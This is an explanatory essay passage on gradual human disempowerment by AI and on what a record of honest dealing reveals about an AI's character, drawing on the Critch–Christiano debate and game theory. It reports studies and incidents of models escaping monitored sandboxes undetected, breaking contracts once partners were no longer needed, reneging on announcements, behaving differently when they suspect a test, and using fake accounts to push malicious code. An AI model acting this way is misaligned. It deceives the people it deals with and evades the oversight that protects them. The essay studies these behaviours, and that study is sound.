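In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why a company would aim to maximise production if its AIs were aligned with its owners. An aligned company would also automate completely, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, so it would compete as well as any company in Critch's story. Competition would force it to produce and invest a great deal, but it could still choose how to use the proceeds, and it would spend them on its shareholders.

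Christiano made the same point about the later steps. An aligned AI chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. A company that lets its owners starve is plainly misaligned, so the danger in the story depends on how misaligned its AIs are. If it didn't, Christiano said, the argument would apply just as well to humans who trade with each other.

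Spending money on owners slows a company's growth, but Christiano considers the effect tiny. Suppose investors on average save 99 percent of their income and one investor saves 95 percent. Christiano estimates that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the share would fall by less than a third.

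Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to carry on without meeting. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this to keep up with its competitors. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to strike a bargain, which Critch attributes partly to antitrust law. The boards are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each AI follows its own board's instructions.

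Critch also thinks that companies can bargain more easily over simple goals, such as producing more, than over complex ones, such as safeguarding human values. Companies that want only to accumulate resources therefore tend to beat those that also want, for example, people to have good relationships with their children. Even investors who care about such things may copy or fund the pure accumulators, because that is the easiest way to gain influence.

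Christiano asked for a concrete example of this advantage. If American and Chinese manufacturers shared their methods, both industries might grow. But competition would eliminate an American firm that gave its methods away, because a firm that charged for them would do better. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both would benefit. But two companies that served their owners faithfully could make the same agreement, so such an agreement doesn't explain why the accumulators would win.

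By the end, Critch had accepted the word "misaligned" for the companies in the story, and Christiano had agreed that an aligned AI won't automatically bargain well. They still disagree about how much a company loses by continuing to serve human ends. Christiano thinks the only large loss comes from aligning an AI with its owner in the first place, so researchers should work on that. Critch thinks failures to coordinate add another large loss, and would rather additional researchers work on how companies and countries can bargain.

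Small differences in growth add up over time. Suppose a company would grow 20 percent a year without board meetings. If the meetings reduce its growth to 19 percent, after 20 years it will be 15 percent smaller than it would have been without them. If they reduce its growth to 10 percent, it will be 82 percent smaller. Christiano is right that the scenario requires companies that have stopped serving their owners. But Critch gives a reason why owners might let this happen one step at a time. If so, better alignment methods would help only if owners were willing to accept slower growth to use them.

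Even perfect alignment with owners wouldn't protect everyone. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the air where its shareholders live. Someone who owns a millionth of the company gets a millionth of the extra profit but breathes the same air as everyone else, and people who own no shares breathe it without getting any of the profit.

Carl Shulman, who helped build the race model of AI development, doubted that governments would let competition go that far. He thought that if honest AI advisers warned American and Chinese leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them, the powers strong enough to stop it would be few enough to reach an agreement. Critch was less confident, and put the probability that a race between cultures ends in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more.

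### Losing influence over culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. It also quotes Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Neither of Critch's figures comes from a model.

The paper gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to do the work, which gives them an incentive to keep people healthy and educated. That incentive disappears if AI replaces the workers.

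For over a century, about 60 percent of American economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can work. As AI takes over their work, more of the economy may serve other customers, including AIs.

Culture had a similar safeguard, because a movement that ruined its followers would die out as their community lost to healthier ones. If AIs can write, spread and select ideas, a movement can grow even while it harms the people who join it.

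States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. This need also limited what rulers could do, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that gets its taxes from AI companies and has automated its police needs its citizens much less.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that when a healthy state repairs a failing economy, the repair can weaken the state. If wages collapse and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, people come to depend on the government for money just as it stops needing their taxes. Meanwhile, companies that profit from replacing people can spend part of the profit on lobbying. All of this can happen without any AI seeking power or breaking a promise.

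### Would all humans lose, or only most of them?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that when human wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human unless AIs can own property. Even if AIs earned wages, companies could add more of them so easily that competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them. Most people might lose their influence to a small group of owners and officials. Davidson thinks that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either a few people gaining nearly all of it or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. The leaders of the main companies and countries would have truthful AIs to warn them and strong reasons to stay in charge.

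In reply to Davidson, Kulveit argued that leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King no longer has much say in how it is spent. Similarly, a government's AIs might serve the government as an institution while politicians approved whatever the AIs proposed. Another commenter answered that kings didn't lose their power so quietly, since Charles I was executed after defying Parliament and James II was deposed. If AIs gained power by similar means, that would be an ordinary violent takeover.

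Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the argument. In this version, AIs don't seek power but use most of the resources they handle for ends that people don't value. They are still the most competitive AIs available, so people who refuse to use them fall behind. People who do use them come to believe that the AIs deserve the resources, and buy AIs that don't tell them otherwise. Davidson found this coherent and more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

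Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. In these scenarios, every reaction makes matters worse, but people who expect to lose their livelihoods might organise against AI and slow or reverse its spread. The criticism is fair but not entirely reassuring, since Jedlička also warns that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

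Other recent papers differ on where the process would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it would begin in culture, because people govern the economy and the state using values they learn from their culture. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes it to the limited attention of governments, which respond to visible emergencies and overlook a slow loss of influence.

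There is little direct evidence of this so far. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting users' picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than usual. This is far from losing control of an economy, but it suggests that customers' choices alone won't eliminate such behaviour.

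### Richer, with a smaller share

People can lose influence while they grow richer. Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all wealth and AIs with 10 percent, and human wealth grows by 2 percent a year while AI wealth grows by 20 percent.

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 110 | 62 | 64% |
| 20 | 134 | 383 | 26% |
| 30 | 163 | 2,374 | 6% |

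After 20 years, humans are 49 percent richer but hold only 26 percent of the total. The AIs overtake them during the 14th year.

The result depends on the gap between the growth rates. If human wealth grew by 18 percent a year, humans would still hold 87 percent of total wealth after 20 years. Human wealth might grow that fast if AIs invested it, as Davidson expects, and if people didn't spend too much of the return. The example also assumes that AIs can own wealth. If people own the AIs and everything the AIs earn, the human share stays at 100 percent, though it may belong to very few people.

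People's absolute wealth matters more than their share of total wealth when they buy goods that producers can make more of, such as bread or medicine, but their share matters for goods in fixed supply. Suppose there are 100 plots of land for rent, and humans and AIs spend the same fraction of their wealth on them. Humans get 90 plots at the start but only 26 after 20 years, because rents have risen more than fivefold while human wealth has risen by half. Humans would keep more plots if AIs had little use for land or the law reserved some for people.

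Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people remain well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. The auction for land shows how the first can turn into the second, depending on what AIs want to buy and how rich they become.

Political influence is in fixed supply too. Each adult gets one vote regardless of wealth, but richer groups can spend more on lobbying. If each side's chance of getting the law it wants equals its share of lobbying spending, and both sides spend the same fraction of their wealth, humans' chance falls from 90 to 26 percent in 20 years. Control can also be lost suddenly. Shareholders with 51 percent of a company's votes can choose its board, but if their share falls to 49 percent, they can be outvoted every time. Military strength may follow the same pattern, which is why a state may refuse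 a profitable deal that enriches its rival more.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI taxes with one funded by oil. The paper says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about at least Saudi Arabia. Saudi citizens are fairly well off but have no national elections, so their country is a better example of prosperity without influence. The paper urges governments to pass a tax on tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

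A loss of influence is harder to reverse later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. In the table, humans still own most of the wealth after ten years and could probably tax the AIs or restrict what they may buy. After 30 years humans own 6 percent, and if wealth buys political and military power, they would need the AIs' consent to do either.

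### Does rivalry among AIs protect people?

In Critch's story, competition drives humans out, whereas in Thompson's model a rival AI can protect them by giving them somewhere to flee. The difference is that people can leave in Thompson's model, while in one version of Critch's story companies can, and countries loosen their rules to attract them.

AIs can also make deals with each other that leave humans no territory. In the fastest version of the production web, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories. To avoid fighting each other, they divide the planet into three sectors, one for each. The agreement prevents a war and benefits all three organisations, but it leaves no sector for humans.

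When supporting people uses resources and brings no competitive benefit, AIs that do it are at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a defender of the paper imagined two teams of humans and AIs. Only the more powerful team will survive the week. The humans in Team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in Team B give the same instruction, but add that humans must stay in charge. Team A survives, but its humans are no longer in charge.

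This result depends on the rule that the more powerful team always survives. If keeping humans in charge makes Team B 2 percent weaker than Team A, Team B is certain to lose under that rule. But if each team's chance of survival equals its share of their combined power, Team B survives 49.5 percent of the time. Competition is therefore most dangerous to people when a small lead decides everything, as it might in a war or a race for a single prize. Critch's fear fits that kind of race. In an ordinary market, a company that spent 2 percent of its income on people would probably lose some business but stay open, which fits Christiano's confidence better.

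Removing the competition wouldn't necessarily make people safer. A single AI with no rivals could be generous without losing ground to a competitor, but if it wasn't generous, people would have no other AI to turn to. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even under one AI with the right goal for human welfare, humans could keep their formal authority but lose its practical effect. Such an AI might work around people's power to overrule it, because losing that power is only a small harm under its goal.

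Rules that apply to every competitor could remove the advantage of neglecting people without ending the rivalry. If Team A also had to keep humans in charge, it would lose the same 2 percent as Team B and have no advantage over it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but warn that such rules work poorly unless widely adopted, and that more burdensome rules create a stronger incentive to get around them. A small number of competitors could watch each other for violations more easily than a large number, but they could also more easily agree to drop the rule together, as the three organisations in Critch's story agreed to divide the Earth.

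## What a record of honest trade shows about the trader

The companies in Critch's story have an excellent record of honest dealing until they no longer need people. Anyone who trusted them because of that record would be wrong about why they were honest. A trader may keep its word because it values fairness, or because it needs its partner and would lose more than it gained by cheating. As long as cheating would leave it worse off, a selfish trader behaves the same way as a fair one.

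Game theorists call a player's hidden character its "type". Behaviour is "pooling" if different types act alike, so that an observer can't tell them apart, and "separating" if they act differently. An honest shop assistant and a dishonest one both leave the till alone while the manager is watching. Their behaviour separates when the manager goes home and forgets to lock the till, because only the dishonest one takes money.

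### What 100 honest deals are worth

Suppose an observer thinks a trader is equally likely to be fair or selfish, then sees it keep 100 deals in a row. To update the odds that the trader is fair, the observer can use Bayes's rule, multiplying the original odds by the chance that a fair trader would keep all 100 deals and dividing by the chance that a selfish one would. If a fair trader never cheats, the first chance is 1, so the result depends on how likely a selfish trader would be to keep them all.

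| What a selfish trader would do | Its chance of a clean record | Chance that this trader is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every deal | 100% | 50% |
| Cheat in 2% of deals | 13% | 88% |
| Cheat in 2% of deals, with half the cheating undetected | 37% | 73% |
| Cheat only after it stops needing its partner | 100% | 50% |

A trader that cheats in 2 percent of deals has a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 in a row without cheating. A fair trader, one that never cheats, is therefore about 7.5 times as likely to produce that record. An observer who began by seeing a 50 percent chance that the trader was fair would raise it to 88 percent. One who began at 10 percent would raise it to 46 percent.

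A record of honest trade is weaker evidence of honesty when cheating can go undetected, and monitors do miss some of it. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, researchers told AI models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitor watched. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Claude Mythos 5.2, tested without its usual safeguards, refused in 64 percent of runs. When it did try to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time.

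If a selfish trader would cheat only after it stopped needing its partner, even 10,000 honest deals would not change the odds that a trader is selfish. All those deals took place while the trader still needed its partner, so they are no evidence of what it would do afterwards. They do suggest that it will keep the next deal if nothing changes, which may be all a customer needs to know.

A few deals kept despite a real temptation to cheat can be better evidence of fairness than a long record without that temptation. If a selfish trader would cheat in half of such deals, seeing a trader keep five out of five raises the chance that it is fair from 50 to 97 percent.

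### How a selfish player builds a reputation

In experiments, people who play games with a known last round often cooperate for a while. Selfish players in these games should cheat from the beginning, by the same backward reasoning that threatened peace in Salib and Goldstein's model. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about the other player's type is enough to explain the cooperation. They adapted the method from their work on the chain-store paradox, in which a shop fights its first competitors to scare off later ones.

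Suppose Birch thinks there is a small chance, *q*, that Alder can only play "tit-for-tat", which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Birch's previous move. A selfish Alder benefits from this doubt. If it cheats while Birch is cooperating, Birch learns that Alder is selfish, and both cheat from then on. So a selfish Alder imitates the tit-for-tat player until the game is nearly over.

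To find out how near, set the payoff for mutual cheating at 0 and for mutual cooperation at 1. Let *a* be the payoff for cheating an honest partner and *b* the payoff for being cheated. Kreps and colleagues prove that a selfish Alder is certain to go on copying Birch while more than

(2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q*

rounds remain. On this scale, the payoffs in the first table for the bottle contract become *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.5. If *q* is 10 percent, the formula gives 52. In a contract of 1,000 rounds, a selfish Alder therefore deals honestly with a cooperative Birch for at least the first 948, and Birch "infers nothing" from any of them. In a contract of 10,000 rounds, the uninformative part lasts for at least 9,948. The cheating may start much later than this, because the formula gives only the earliest point at which it could begin.

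Birch may even know that Alder is selfish. If Alder isn't sure that Birch knows, Birch does best to pretend to be deceived and collect the gains from cooperation. An outsider therefore can't conclude from a long partnership that the partners trust each other.

The result depends on what the players are unsure about. In another version of the model, each player thinks the other might simply enjoy mutual cooperation. Both players must have this doubt for long cooperation to be possible, and even then it is only one of several equilibria. The tit-for-tat version has some support from the laboratory. Andreoni and Miller tested it on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted the participants' behaviour well.

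### Language models in the last round

A known last round separates the types because a selfish player has no future exchanges left to protect. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models play games that included several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the instructions gave the number in advance.

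Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and 57 percent of the time in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87 percent and was still above 54 percent in the ninth round, but never cooperated in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. In experiments, people typically cooperate between 10 and 20 percent of the time in the last round.

Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to behave like Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro. If the player cooperates in the last round, it must be Opus-like. If it cheats, there is still a 30 percent chance that it is Opus-like, because Opus 4.6 cheated in 43 percent of last rounds. Some of that cheating may have been retaliation, because many of Opus 4.6's opponents were programs that cheated, and it usually cooperated after an opponent had cooperated but rarely after a betrayal.

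Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro to the selfish player in Kreps and colleagues' model, and suggests that Anthropic's training made Opus 4.6 value cooperation for its own sake. But Affonso couldn't rule out that Opus 4.6 had only failed to apply the selfish reasoning. The newest models in the study also played each combination of game and opponent only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Mistakes can look like fairness too. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a Gemini model's explanation that it cooperated to maximise its own score. The model reasoned that the game had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round and would therefore last four rounds on average. The correct average is 1.33 rounds. Mutual cooperation would earn 4 points on average, while cheating a partner who then retaliated for the rest of the game would earn 5.33, so a selfish player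 that calculated correctly would have cheated immediately.

Other experiments also found that cooperation broke down near the end of the game. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents repeatedly chose how much to produce. They would have earned the most together by producing 3.75 units each. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round, and in the last round the study recorded an output of 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports a similar collapse of cooperation in ten-round games with three agents.

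When players don't know which round is the last, selfish and fair players again behave alike. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds, but didn't tell the models the length. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent to the end, a result that selfish players could have produced as easily as fair ones.

A model's written reasoning may reveal which type of trader it is sooner than its behaviour does. *M3-BENCH* (2026) describes a game in which Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and cheated in the tenth. Its messages to the other player stayed friendly throughout, but its reasoning became more opportunistic before it cheated.

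### After the goods arrive

A partner can also stop being useful before a contract ends, as when a supplier has delivered everything and is waiting for the last payment. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested this with 11-week supply contracts that alternated between payments and deliveries. A language model took one side, and in the main comparison the other side was a program that kept the contract for as long as the model did. The model was told to maximise its own payoff, and it faced no court penalty or loss of future business for breaking the contract.

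As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol met its obligations on 83 percent of its turns but broke 90 percent of its contracts, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke 42 percent of its contracts. In one case it delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then deliberately stopped. Models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the cheating.

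Forbidding the models to break a contract first, or telling them that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches the most. With guidance of this kind, they broke between 2.8 and 13.1 percent of contracts. A model that obeys the prohibition has shown that it follows instructions, at least in that setting. But a selfish trader would also behave better if it expected more business from the same partner, so telling the models to expect it only makes selfish and honest traders harder to tell apart.

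A clean record in one kind of deal may not carry over to another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, agents wrote a private plan, announced what they would do, and then acted. In one game, the group's reward equals the lowest effort that any member makes, so an agent that breaks a promise to work hard also lowers its own reward. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in that game. In another game, where one member had to give up some of its own reward to save the group, the same model broke 62 percent of its announcements.

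Breaking an announcement can also benefit the group. In a game where diners split the bill equally, agents running Llama 4 Maverick usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off.

It is also unclear how well models use one another's records. *CoopEval* (2026) finds that telling agents about a stranger's past behaviour helped cooperation much less than having them meet the same partner repeatedly. More detailed histories slightly reduced cooperation.

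### People outside the deal

A trader's treatment of outsiders is better evidence of fairness than its treatment of a partner it needs, because outsiders have no trade to withdraw. This evidence is strongest when the partner is unlikely to find out, since a selfish trader might be kind to outsiders to impress the partner.

Investigators got some evidence of this kind from a security incident in July 2026. During an AISI test of its hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software used by people who had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving the code.

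*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. A customer who checked only the quality of the model's assigned work would have missed this.

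### Bigger temptations and suspected tests

Suppose a selfish trader expects its future business with a partner to be worth 500. It will honor a thousand deals if cheating on each would gain it only 50, much like the learned deviator in Diplomacy. If cheating would gain 5,000, only a fair trader will still keep its word. A jump in the stakes therefore distinguishes a selfish trader from a fair one, but a partner who waits for a real jump to tell them apart may lose 5,000.

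The obvious solution is to test the trader with a decoy, a temptation that looks real but isn't. If the selfish trader cheats when the temptation is real, it gains 5,000 and loses the 500 of future business, for a net gain of 4,500. If it cheats on a decoy, it gains nothing and loses the 500. It does better to stay honest if it thinks the chance of a decoy is above 90 percent, and an unusually large temptation is a good reason to suspect one.

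Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in one test. That figure is the share of runs, not the model's confidence that it was being evaluated. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model voiced such suspicions so often, which made the results unreliable.

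A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the forum user cheema points out that in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, readings of Mythos 5.2's internal states linked its belief that it was in a test to a substantive choice. Anthropic didn't report how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In the studies summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of the effect vary between models, although models that voice suspicion often behave more safely.

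If a selfish trader recognises four out of five decoys and cheats in the rest, passing one decoy raises the chance that a trader is fair from 50 to only 56 percent. Passing ten would raise it to 90 percent, but only if a selfish trader recognised each decoy independently of the others. In practice, a model that has learned what tests look like may recognise all ten.

A model that suspects it is in a test can also behave worse than it would outside one, because believing that nobody is real removes a reason for restraint. But Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning this way, and Järviniemi, Souly and their co-authors recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they knew they were in a test.

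### Honesty as a habit

The selfish trader described so far recalculates what is profitable before every deal, but real traders may not. Someone who has kept promises for thirty years may go on keeping them after retirement out of habit, and training could give an AI a similarly stable disposition. A long record would then be better evidence than the reputation models imply, even if the honesty began as a way to earn rewards.

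Opus 4.6's cooperation in last rounds supports this view, as does the lesser cooperation people show when they have nothing more to gain. A larger study, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), also found less calculation than one might fear. It gave 23 models opportunities to act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down, and varied the circumstances over more than 600,000 samples. There was only a small and inconsistent effect from whether a human would review the model's actions, and likewise from whether the forbidden action would achieve anything. The researchers take the second result as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences.

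They also caution that the models may not have noticed the differences, some of which were subtle, and that some models suspected a test. A conflict between the model's goals and people's did affect behaviour, increasing misconduct in most of the cases where its effect was clear.

A model can also cooperate in one setting and break its word in another. Opus 4.6 cooperated in many last rounds but went back on most of its announcements in the game where one member had to pay for the group. Opus 5, a later model from the same company, broke many supply contracts when instructed to maximise its own payoff.

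A habit also does not necessarily pass from one model to its successor. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. This is a problem for arguments that rely on experience with earlier models, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly does when it argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in current ones.

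Training has the same problem as trade. If honesty earned the highest reward in every training exercise, a model that learned to be honest would score the same as one that learned to do whatever earned the most reward. Developers could tell them apart by including exercises in which cheating earns more reward, but if they then punished every model that cheated, some models might learn to recognise these exercises and avoid cheating in them.
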